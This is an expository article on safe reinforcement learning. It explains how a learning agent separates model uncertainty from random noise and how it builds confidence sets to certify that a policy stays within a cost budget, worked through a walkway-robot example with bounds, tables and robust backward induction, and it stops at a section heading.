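# Model uncertainty and random noise in safe reinforcement learning: which policies count as safe, and why

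## What does it mean to call a policy safe when the model is learned?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that represents harm, and limits how much of it the agent may incur. Whether a policy, or way of acting, stays within that limit depends on how the environment responds. Outside simulators and board games, usually nobody knows this exactly, so the agent has to learn it from observations. A claim that a policy is safe therefore depends on the data the agent has so far and the assumptions it uses to draw conclusions from them.

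### States, actions, cost and budget

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. A full list of these transition probabilities is a model of the environment. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

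A *constrained* Markov decision process, a framework that goes back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, attaches both a reward and a cost to each step. In the example that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use, a robot heads for a destination: the closer it is, the higher its reward, and each collision with an obstacle costs 1. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi, M^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, M^*) \le d .$$

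Here $M^*$ is the true model, $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of one run, and $d$ is the budget, the highest expected cost the designer allows. A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward and maximise a single score, but then enough reward would offset any amount of harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason for keeping the two separate.

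### A robot on a walkway

Suppose a robot carries goods across a walkway and slips with probability $p$ on each crossing, independently. Every crossing earns reward. The first slip of the day has a cost of 1 and later slips add nothing, so the expected cost of a day equals the probability of at least one slip, and a limit on that probability fits the formula above. The owner sets the budget at 5%.

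A policy here is simply a number of crossings per day, $k$. The robot gets through all of them without a slip with probability $(1-p)^k$, which gives

$$J_c = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

The true value of $p$ is 0.02, so the daily risk is 2% for crossing once, 3.96% for crossing twice and 5.88% for crossing three times. Only the first two policies are within the budget, so a robot that knew $p$ would cross twice a day. This robot does not know $p$ and learns about it on a tethered test rig, a copy of the walkway with a harness that catches the robot, where it can observe slips without harm. The example assumes that the rig is exactly as slippery as the walkway.

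A policy can keep to its budget and still lead to accidents. A robot that crosses twice a day will slip on about 14 days a year, and by the definition its policy is safe. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a training method for hard constraints, objects to this formulation. It notes that most earlier work allows a positive amount of cost (25, for instance, in the simulated tasks of Safety Gymnasium), whereas in a truly safety-critical setting no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but as long as $p$ is above zero, the only walkway policy that meets a budget of zero is never to cross. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) similarly observes that, for robots in general, standing still is often safe but often fails to get the job done. Someone has to choose the budget, since it can't be derived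 from the mathematics.

### Ignorance and noise

The robot cannot know whether it will slip tomorrow, for two separate reasons. It does not know $p$, and even if it did, it could not predict the outcome of a particular crossing.

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of the true transition probabilities, and relevant data can reduce it. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass the engineers know only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass affects how the car accelerates, so their predictions are uncertain too, and weighing the car more accurately would remove much of that uncertainty. Aleatoric noise is the randomness in the outcome that would remain if the transition probabilities were known exactly. The same car, accelerated repeatedly with the same force, will not reach the same speed every time, because of small effects that nobody can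 track. Rigter (2022) explains in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that data reduce uncertainty about a decision process's transition function, but results would still vary from run to run for an agent that knew the function perfectly.

On the walkway, the robot is ignorant of the exact value of $p$ if it knows only that $p$ lies between 1% and 4%. Even if it knew that one crossing in fifty ends in a slip, it couldn't predict which crossings those would be, because of noise. The robot faces both ignorance and noise because the unknown $p$ is itself the probability of a random event.

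Many recent algorithms build the separation into their equations. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $f^*$ an unknown function and $w_t$ random noise. Together $f^*$ and $w_t$ determine the transition probabilities. The agent's data narrow down $f^*$ and leave the spread of $w_t$ as it was. The expected cost already averages over $w_t$, so noise enters the safety constraint even when the agent knows everything there is to know about $f^*$.

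The line between model uncertainty and random noise is less firm than the definitions suggest, because what counts as noise depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, even though people treat a coin toss as the standard case of pure chance. Similarly, if the robot measured the grip of each plank before stepping on it, some of the randomness represented by the single number $p$ would become something the robot could learn.

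The word "relevant" in the definition of model uncertainty also matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on one unknown bit. No amount of the data the system normally receives reduces that uncertainty, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. The unknown bit is not noise, though an observer with only the usual data could easily mistake it for noise. Likewise, ten thousand crossings on a rig that is always dry would teach the robot nothing about the walkway in frost.

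### Truly safe, certified and possibly safe

As data come in, the robot can rule out some values of $p$. The set of plausible models, $\mathcal{M}$, contains every transition model that the data and the prior assumptions have not ruled out at a stated confidence $1-\delta$. The set is well-calibrated if it contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wendl and colleagues require this to hold over all rounds of learning at once, so the guarantee does not weaken as the agent keeps using the set.

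In the walkway example, the confidence parameter $\delta$ and the budget $d$ are both small probabilities and are easy to mix up. The budget limits how often the robot may slip, while the confidence parameter limits the chance that the set doesn't contain the true model. If it doesn't, any conclusion based on the set may be wrong.

With $\mathcal{M}$ in hand, "safe" can mean three things:

- A policy is **truly safe** if $J_c(\pi, M^*) \le d$: it keeps within the budget under the true model.
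- A policy is **certified** if $\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, M) \le d$: it keeps within the budget under every plausible model, including the worst.
- A policy is **possibly safe** if $\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, M) \le d$: at least one plausible model puts it within the budget.

Suppose the rig data are consistent with values of $p$ from 0.01 to 0.04. This range is invented for illustration, but the rest follows from it by arithmetic.

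| Crossings per day | Risk if p = 0.01 | True risk (p = 0.02) | Risk if p = 0.04 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | certified |
| 2 | 1.99% | 3.96% | 7.84% | truly safe, not certified |
| 3 | 2.97% | 5.88% | 11.53% | possibly safe, in truth unsafe |

The certified set holds one policy, the truly safe set two and the possibly safe set all three, each inside the next. This nesting is general. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true model, then for any policy the true cost cannot exceed the largest cost over $\mathcal{M}$ and cannot fall below the smallest:

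$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, M) \;\le\; J_c(\pi, M^*) \;\le\; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, M) .$$

If the right-hand side is within the budget, so is the middle, so every certified policy is truly safe. If the middle is within the budget, so is the left-hand side, so every truly safe policy is possibly safe. The argument holds for all policies at once, so the agent can search the certified set for the policy with the highest reward and still rely on the safety guarantee.

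Researchers mostly call the inner set pessimistic and the outer set optimistic. As and colleagues base their safe set of policies on the largest expected cost over the plausible models. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same idea to places instead of policies. Their robot's dynamics are known, but the locations of the obstacles are not, so the pessimistic set under-approximates the truly safe region and the optimistic set over-approximates it. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) sort the terrain around a planetary rover in this way. They keep the rover within the pessimistic set and steer it towards spots from which it might certify more ground as safe.

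All of this depends on the set containing the true value. If the robot had ended up with a range of 0.005 to 0.015, it would have calculated a worst-case risk of 4.43% for three crossings. It would then have certified a policy whose real risk is 5.88%, and nothing in its calculation would have revealed the error.

The robot cannot see the column of true risks. As far as it can tell, crossing twice and crossing three times each might or might not be within the budget. Only one of them is, and the robot needs more data to tell which. If further crossings on the rig lowered the upper end of the range enough, the robot could certify two crossings a day, even though the walkway had not changed. A policy can also lose its certificate if new data or a discarded assumption brings worse models back into consideration. A certified policy is therefore more accurately called *provisionally safe*, because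 its certification depends on the present data and assumptions.

Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, because no policy can be certified safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics. Even in the walkway example, we must assume that $p$ stays the same from one crossing to the next, that slips are independent, and that the rig matches the real walkway.

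### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

The constrained problem, as stated above, asks for one good policy. It does not mention what the agent does on the way to finding it. A stricter requirement applies the budget to every policy the agent runs while it learns. If $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$ (one run from start to finish), then

$$J_c(\pi_n, M^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } n .$$

For Wendl and colleagues, the central point of safe exploration is that an agent may perform poorly for a while as it learns but must stay safe throughout.

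According to Vignola and colleagues, many algorithms for constrained problems guarantee safety only once they have converged, and may break the constraint before that. *SB-TRPO* explicitly addresses the safety of the learned policy at deployment, not exploration during training. That is reasonable if training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more protection during training, though its algorithm may run unsafe policies in an opening estimation phase. After that phase, every policy it runs, and the one it finally returns, has zero violation with high probability, and the total violation has a ceiling that does not grow however long learning continues. The algorithm therefore fully meets the standard of safety at the end of training, but not the stricter standard of safety throughout training, since an opening phase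 on a real walkway could cause real slips.

Averages can hide the same problem. A robot that crosses once on Monday and three times on Tuesday has an average risk of 3.94% a day, but it still exceeds its 5% budget on Tuesday. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, rule this out by requiring the constraint to hold in each episode separately. They don't require it to hold at every step, which they consider too conservative for some tasks, such as flying a drone that can briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery doesn't run out. Murali and colleagues want safety at every step, with high probability, because a single violation in their setting can wreck the rover.

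Safety during learning is hard because the agent needs data most at the start, when its set of plausible models is widest and its set of certified policies is smallest. If it may only run certified policies, it can only gather the data that those policies produce. With no data and no assumptions about $p$, the walkway robot could certify only staying where it is, which would teach it nothing about slipping.

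The standard approach is to assume a starting policy known to be safe before learning begins. As and colleagues assume a non-empty set of such policies, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Vignola and colleagues require a policy that stays below the budget by some fixed margin under every model their prior assumptions admit, and Kitamura and colleagues likewise require a known policy with a safety margin. The walkway robot doesn't need one because it can practise on the rig, where it can slip any number of times and collect as many crossings as its owner is willing to wait for before it carries anything across the real walkway.

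## How do observations become a set of plausible transition probabilities?

Suppose the robot crosses the rig 200 times and slips 4 times. The obvious estimate of $p$ is 4/200, or 0.02. This is the true value, but the robot can't know that, because a walkway with $p = 0.03$ would also produce 4 slips in 200 crossings fairly often. To turn these counts into a set of plausible models, the robot has to decide which values of $p$ would make its observations too surprising.

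### One unknown probability

Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* that a policy planned with the estimated probabilities alone may satisfy the safety constraint under them but violate it under the true ones. On the walkway, a robot with $p = 0.02$ has a 67% chance of getting through its first 20 crossings without a slip. If it does, it would estimate $p$ as zero, and any number of crossings per day would look safe.

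An exact upper bound avoids this. For each candidate value of $p$, the robot computes the probability of seeing 4 slips or fewer. The larger $p$ is, the smaller this probability becomes, and the upper bound $p_U$ is the value at which it has fallen to 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{200}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{200-i} = 0.05 .$$

The solution is $p_U = 0.0452$. The same calculation, using the probability of 4 or more slips, gives a lower bound of 0.0069. These are the Clopper–Pearson bounds.

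The upper bound can fall below the true $p$ only if the number of slips was in the lowest 5% of what that $p$ produces. So whatever the true $p$ is, the upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time. The lower bound is likewise too high at most 5% of the time, so the range from 0.7% to 4.5% has 90% confidence. The upper end matters most for safety, and here it is just low enough to certify one crossing a day.

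More crossings narrow the range. With 40 slips in 2,000 crossings, the estimate is still 2%, but the bounds are now about 1.5% and 2.6%. Ten times the data makes the range roughly three and a half times narrower, close to the usual rule that width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

### Several possible next states

Most environments have more than two outcomes per action. The robot might cross cleanly, stumble, drop its load or fall. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent counts how often it has tried $a$ in $s$ and computes the fraction of those tries that led to each next state. These fractions form an estimated distribution $\hat p$ over $m$ possible next states, and the agent needs to know how far the true distribution $p$ could be from $\hat p$.

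One common measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute errors over all the next states:

$$\|\hat p - p\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat p_i - p_i| .$$

Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved a bound on this distance in 2003. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it in a sharper form that depends on the true distribution. The version that needs no such knowledge is

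$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; (2^m - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of tries. The L1 distance is twice the largest error that $\hat p$ makes about any *group* of next states, such as "stumble or fall". For one fixed group, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of $\varepsilon/2$ or more to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^m - 2$ groups, leaving out the empty one and the one that contains everything, and the bound adds up their failure probabilities.

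Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the radius of the set:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^m-2}{\delta}} .$$

With 200 tries and $\delta = 0.1$, the radius is 0.17 for two next states, 0.30 for ten and 0.85 for a hundred. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so 200 tries leave the probabilities of a hundred outcomes quite uncertain. A tighter inequality could shrink the radius only to a limited extent. Mardia and colleagues measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way of comparing distributions. They show that for $m$ equally likely outcomes the average error is at least about $(m-1)/2n$ once $n$ is at least $15m$. The agent needs many more observations than there are outcomes to learn a distribution accurately.

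For the walkway, the L1 bound is far looser than the exact one. Its radius of 0.17 covers the errors on "slip" and "no slip" together, so the error on $p$ alone can be up to 0.087. This puts the upper end of the range at 10.7%, compared with 4.5% for the exact bound. The L1 bound is looser because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for a fair coin, whose results vary much more than those of a rare event.

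The alternative is a separate interval for each next state. Mazumdar and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the estimated variance into account. Their interval extends on either side of $\hat p_i$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p_i (1-\hat p_i)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14\,L}{3n},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm that grows as $\delta$ shrinks. When an outcome is rare, $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is small, and so is the first term. The second term is large at first but falls off faster as data accumulate. At 200 crossings it still dominates, and the interval is no better than the L1 bound. At 10,000 crossings it is about half as wide.

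An interval Markov decision process has an interval for every transition probability. It belongs to a broader family, the uncertain or robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over next states. Badings and colleagues describe L1 sets as the most common choice of set in reinforcement learning. In their example of how intervals constrain one another, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two must add up to 1 and the second is at most 0.4, so the first must be at least 0.6.

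These sets normally let the distribution for each state and action vary independently of the others, an assumption called rectangularity. This makes worst-case calculations tractable, but it can also add implausible models. For example, if a robot crosses two walkways exposed to the same frost, a rectangular set still includes the case in which one is icy and the other is dry.

### A belief instead of a set

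A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it as data arrive. For a list of outcome probabilities the standard prior is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive number $\alpha_i$ for each next state, which acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations. After $n_i$ real observations of each outcome, the updated belief, or posterior, is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i + n_i$. The expected probability of outcome $i$ is

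$$\frac{\alpha_i + n_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + n_j)} .$$

If the robot starts with one imaginary slip and one imaginary clean crossing, every value of $p$ is equally likely before the rig data. After the data, the expected value of $p$ is 5/202, or about 2.5%, and the posterior probability that $p$ is below 4.5% is 95%.

That nearly matches the exact bound, but it means something different. The exact bound comes from a method that is right at least 95% of the time whatever $p$ is. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief given the data and the prior, so it changes with the prior. If the robot had started with 1 imaginary slip and 99 imaginary clean crossings, the same 200 real crossings would put the 95% point at 3.0%. That prior may be sensible if the manufacturer has tested a hundred similar walkways, but if it is a guess, the robot has lowered its worst-case slip probability by a third without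 evidence.

A Dirichlet posterior also rules out no value of $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent has to cut off the tails to get a set of plausible models. That set contains the true model with the stated probability only on average over models drawn from the prior. For a particular true model, the probability may be lower. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents sets of plausible models and posterior sampling as alternative ways to explore efficiently. An agent that explores for reward can use either, but a certificate that must hold whichever model is true requires the set.

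### Checking after every crossing

The exact bound assumes that the robot chose the number of crossings in advance and looked at the results only once. An agent that learns as it goes updates its set repeatedly, and each update is another chance for the bound to be wrong.

Suppose a robot on a slipperier walkway, with $p = 0.05$, recomputes its 95% upper bound after every crossing. The bound can first drop below the true value at crossing 59, if there have been no slips, which has a probability of 4.8%. If it doesn't, it can next do so at crossing 93 with one slip, and then at crossing 124 with two. By then, the probability that the bound has been wrong at least once is 9.3%, nearly double the 5% the robot assumes. If the robot kept checking forever, the bound would eventually fail with certainty, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

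This is especially dangerous because a robot waiting for permission to cross will act on the first favourable bound. Wendl and colleagues therefore require the set to be well-calibrated over all updates at once. The simplest way to build such a set is to divide $\delta$ among the statements that could turn out false, so that their shares add up to no more than $\delta$.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Their algorithm, UCRL2, uses its set to pursue reward optimistically, but a safety method can build the same set. They allow the L1 bound for one state and action, at time $t$ and after a given number of visits, to fail with probability at most

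$$\frac{\delta}{20\,t^7 S A} .$$

The number of visits is itself random, since it depends on where the agent chose to go. They therefore add up the failure probabilities for every possible number of visits, of which there are fewer than $t$, and this uses up one factor of $t$. Adding over all $SA$ pairs of states and actions removes $SA$ and leaves $\delta/(20t^6)$. The bounds on the rewards contribute another $\delta/(60t^6)$, so the total at time $t$ is below $\delta/(15t^6)$. The sum of these over all times, however long the agent runs, is well under $\delta$. The radius of the resulting set for a pair visited $n$ times is

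$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S \ln(2At/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Mazumdar and colleagues fix the number of episodes $K$ in advance and divide $\delta$ among states, actions and episodes, so that $L = \ln(2SAK/\delta)$. Their test problem has five states, two actions and $\delta = 0.01$, so $L$ is 7.6 for one episode and 14.5 for a thousand. Because $L$ grows logarithmically with $K$, planning for a thousand episodes instead of one widens the first term of the interval by only 38%.

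The constants in such proofs can matter more than the splitting. The table applies each method to the walkway, treated as two states with one action, with $\delta = 0.1$.

| Method | Looks covered | Upper end, 4 slips in 200 | Upper end, 200 slips in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | one | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| L1 bound | one | 10.7% | 3.2% |
| Bernstein interval of Mazumdar and colleagues, with $L = \ln 20$ | one | 12.4% | 2.6% |
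| L1 set of Jaksch and colleagues | all | 56% | 11.2% |

Jaksch and colleagues chose their constants for a clean proof about long-run reward, and a robot should not use them unchanged. If the robot's owner plans to check the data exactly ten times, the robot can use the exact binomial bound with a failure probability of 0.5% at each check. After 4 slips in 200 crossings, its upper bound on the slip probability then rises from 4.5% to 6.2%. This increase is modest, but it means the robot can no longer certify even one crossing a day on a budget of 5%.

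### When no state comes up twice

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same state many times. A robot that brakes from 1.37 metres per second may never again brake from exactly that speed. It has to use what it learned there to predict what happens at 1.4, which requires assuming that similar situations have similar results.

As before, the next state is $s' = f(s,a) + w$, an unknown function plus random noise. Many methods learn $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a prior guess $\mu_0$ for $f$ and a kernel $\kappa(z,z')$, which specifies how closely related the values of $f$ are at two inputs $z$ and $z'$, each a state-action pair. When the state has several coordinates, such as position and speed, each coordinate gets its own Gaussian process.

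Suppose the agent has tried inputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$ by update $n$ and observed results $y_1, \dots, y_N$, collected in the vector $y$. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between all pairs of these inputs, $\kappa_N(z)$ the list of kernel values between them and a new input $z$, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the noise. The posterior mean and variance at $z$ are

$$\mu_n(z) = \mu_0(z) + \kappa_N(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\big(y - \mu_0(Z)\big),$$

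$$\sigma_n^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - \kappa_N(z)^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\kappa_N(z),$$

where $\mu_0(Z)$ lists the prior guesses at the inputs already tried and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With a single observation, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.25, and the robot slides half a metre further than the prior guess. At the speed it tried, the predicted slide increases by 0.40 metres and the variance falls from 1 to 0.20. At a nearby speed with a kernel value of 0.8, the prediction increases by 0.32 metres and the variance falls to 0.49. At a speed so different that the kernel value is zero, neither changes. The variance does not depend on how far the robot slid, so the agent can calculate how much an observation would reduce its uncertainty before making it.

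The posterior is a belief, like the Dirichlet. To turn it into a set, the agent keeps every function within a band around the mean:

$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \;\le\; \beta_n\, \sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for every input } z .$$

For a state with several coordinates, the condition applies to each of them. Every function in the band, combined with the noise distribution, gives one plausible set of transition probabilities. The multiplier $\beta_n$ has to be large enough for the band to contain the true $f$ everywhere and at every update. Vignola and colleagues adapt a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan and use

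$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_N + 1 + \ln\frac{q}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $q$ is the number of state coordinates.

The first term, $B$, is an assumed limit on how far the true function departs from the prior guess. This departure is measured by the kernel's norm, which is larger when the departure is greater or more abrupt than the kernel leads one to expect. Before any data arrive, the limit keeps the true function within $B\sqrt{\kappa(z,z)}$ of the prior guess. The theorem assumes that the designer knows $B$ rather than estimating it from data. A designer who trusts a simulator can use it as the prior guess and choose $B$ to reflect the largest gap expected between simulator and reality.

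The second ingredient, $\gamma_N$, is the largest information gain that any $N$ observations could provide:

$$\gamma_N = \max_{z_1,\dots,z_N} \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2} K\right).$$

In the braking example, the information gain is 0.80 for one observation, 1.10 for two at the same speed, and 1.61 for two at unrelated speeds. The second observation at the same speed adds less because it mostly repeats the first. When observations can give the agent information about many unrelated aspects of $f$, noise can cause a separate error in each, and the band must be wide enough to allow for all of them. The information gain term accounts for this, as splitting $\delta$ among states, actions and times does for counts.

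The confidence parameter $\delta$ has little effect on the multiplier because it enters only through $\ln(q/\delta)$, which divides the allowed failure probability among the $q$ state coordinates. With $B = 1$, four coordinates, $\gamma_N = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 6.5. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller raises it to 6.9, whereas raising $\gamma_N$ to 40 raises it to 10.5.

So $\beta_n$ grows as data come in, and the band narrows only where $\sigma_n$ shrinks faster than $\beta_n$ grows. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that $\gamma_N$ grows slowly enough for its cube to become negligible compared with $N$. They note that common kernels meet this condition.

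*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst-case $\gamma_N$ with the information in the data the agent has collected, which is never larger. It also keeps a function in the set only if the function has stayed inside every band so far, so the set can never grow. This is legitimate because the guarantee covers all updates at once, and if every band contains the true function, so does their overlap. With ordinary 95% bands, each new overlap could permanently exclude the true function.

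### Samples and neural networks

A band contains infinitely many functions, and finding the worst of them for a given policy is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of functions at random from the Gaussian process prior and enforce the safety constraint on each, with a margin. They prove that if the number of draws $M$ satisfies

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\left(1 - e^{-q\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)},$$

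then with probability at least $1-\delta$ at least one of them lies within $\zeta$ of the true function everywhere. Here $\phi(\zeta)$ depends on the kernel and grows as the designer asks for a closer match.

Because $q$ is in the exponent, the required number of draws grows quickly with the number of state coordinates. If $B = 1$, $\phi(\zeta) = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a state with one coordinate needs 35 draws, and a state with four needs about 66,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover the smaller number.

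For robots with many sensors and joints, Vignola and colleagues also offer a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks. It trains several networks on the same data, usually from different random starting points, so that each becomes a slightly different model of $f$. Their predictions should be similar where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little. The agent uses the spread of these predictions in place of $\sigma_n$, or requires a policy to stay within the budget under every network.

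Prajapat and colleagues say that their method would work with other kinds of model if they have an error bound like the one for Gaussian processes, but an ordinary ensemble has no such bound. No $B$ limits how far the truth can be from the networks, and no formula gives $\beta_n$, so the designer has to choose a multiplier by trial. There is also no guarantee that one of five or ten trained networks is close to the true function, since the networks are not draws from the prior in the sampling theorem.

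Networks with the same design and the same data can also make the same errors. For example, five networks trained on braking from speeds of up to 2 metres per second might all continue the trend in a nearly straight line up to 4 metres per second and agree closely, although the distance a braking robot slides grows with the square of its speed. The agent would then treat their agreement as a sign that the predictions are accurate. Testing the ensemble on held-out data can expose this kind of error only at speeds the robot has already tried.

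## How does the set of plausible models decide which policies count as safe?

After 4 slips in 200 crossings, the robot's exact bounds on $p$ are 0.7% and 4.5%. The robot must use that range to choose a number of crossings per day. The usual rule is the pessimistic test, which certifies a policy only if its cost is at most $d$ under the worst plausible model.

### Three rules for the same data

On the walkway, a higher $p$ always means more risk, so the worst plausible model is the upper end of the range. At 4.5%, one crossing a day is just within the 5% budget but two have a risk of 8.8%, so the pessimistic robot crosses once. A robot that used its best estimate of 2% would cross twice, at an estimated risk of 3.96%. A robot that accepted any policy within the budget under *some* plausible model would use the lower end, 0.7%, and cross up to seven times a day. The real risk of seven crossings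 is 13.2%.

The table shows how many daily crossings each rule allows when the estimate stays at 2% and only the amount of data changes.

| Rig data | Range for p | Pessimistic rule | Best estimate | Safe under some plausible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 slip in 50 | 0.1% to 9.1% | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 slips in 200 | 0.7% to 4.5% | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 40 slips in 2,000 | 1.5% to 2.6% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 slips in 10,000 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

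Wider uncertainty shrinks the certified set and enlarges the possibly safe set in any problem, because adding a model to $\mathcal{M}$ can only raise a policy's largest cost over $\mathcal{M}$ and lower its smallest. The best-estimate rule doesn't depend on the width of the uncertainty, so it gives the same answer after 50 crossings as after 10,000 if the estimate is the same.

The best-estimate rule happens to give the right answer here, but it is less reliable than this result suggests. If the robot repeated its 200 crossings on the rig with $p = 0.02$, it would have a 43% chance of seeing three or fewer slips. Its estimate would then allow three or more crossings a day, which is over the budget. The pessimistic rule makes that mistake only if the robot sees no slips, which happens 1.8% of the time. The rule based on the lower end of the range makes it 95% of the time.

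Optimism still has uses. Badings and colleagues describe choosing the best-case model as a common way to explore in reinforcement learning, where a wrong guess usually loses only some reward. For safety, the lower end of the range at least lets the agent rule out policies that exceed the budget even under the best plausible model.

### Finding the worst case one step at a time

The walkway example has one unknown number, and the worse end of its range is obvious. Most problems have a separate set of unknown probabilities for every state and action, so the agent has to search for the worst combination. When there are finitely many states and each probability is known to lie in an interval, robust backward induction finds that combination exactly.

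Suppose a sensor now records once a second whether the robot is steady, wobbling or fallen. A run starts with the robot steady and lasts four seconds, but a fall ends it early. The reward is the distance covered. A fall has a cost of 1, and the budget is again 5%. When the robot wobbles, it can keep walking or pause to regain its balance. The intervals below are invented for illustration.

| State and action | Fallen next | Wobbling next | Steady next |
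|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, walk | 0–1% | 5–10% | 85–95% |
| Wobbling, keep walking | 2–10% | 10–30% | 60–80% |
| Wobbling, pause | 0–2% | 10–20% | 80–90% |

Let $V_t(s)$ be the worst-case probability of a fall in the remaining $t$ seconds, starting from state $s$. With no time left, it is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. For a given policy $\pi$, each earlier value follows from the one after it:

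$$V_t(s) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{t-1}(s') ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that respects the intervals and adds up to 1.

The maximisation inside this formula is easy. Every next state first gets the lower end of its interval. The leftover probability then goes to the worst next state until it reaches the upper end of its interval, then to the second worst, and so on until none is left. For a steady robot, the lower ends are 0% for falling, 5% for wobbling and 85% for staying steady, which leaves 10 percentage points. Falling gets one point, wobbling gets five, and staying steady gets the last four. The worst distribution is therefore 1%, 10% and 89%. For a wobbling robot, it is 10%, 30% and 60% if the robot keeps walking, and 2%, 18% and 80% if it pauses.

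With one second left, the worst-case risk is just the largest chance of falling at once. With more time left, the calculation adds the risk of falling later. For a robot that always keeps walking and has three seconds left, it is

$$V_3(\text{steady}) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.136 + 0.89 \times 0.0289 = 0.0493 .$$

Here 0.136 and 0.0289 are the values for a wobbling and a steady robot with two seconds left. The full results are:

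| Seconds left | Steady, never pauses | Wobbling, never pauses | Steady, always pauses | Wobbling, always pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 10.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 2.89% | 13.60% | 2.09% | 3.16% |
| 3 | 4.93% | 15.81% | 3.18% | 4.24% |
| 4 | 6.97% | 17.70% | 4.25% | 5.30% |

Never pausing would pass the test on a three-second run, but it fails over four seconds, with a worst-case risk of 6.97%. Always pausing when the robot wobbles passes, with a worst-case risk of 4.25%. Mixing the two policies fails. Even if the robot skips the pause in only one of the seconds in which it might be wobbling, the worst-case risk is between 5.05% and 5.11%, depending on which second it skips. So only the policy that always pauses is certified, though the robot may cover less ground under it.

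To find the safest policy instead of checking a given one, the agent takes the action with the lowest worst-case value in each state at each time. Badings and colleagues compare this to a game in which the agent picks the actions and an adversary picks the probabilities.

### What independence across states and times costs

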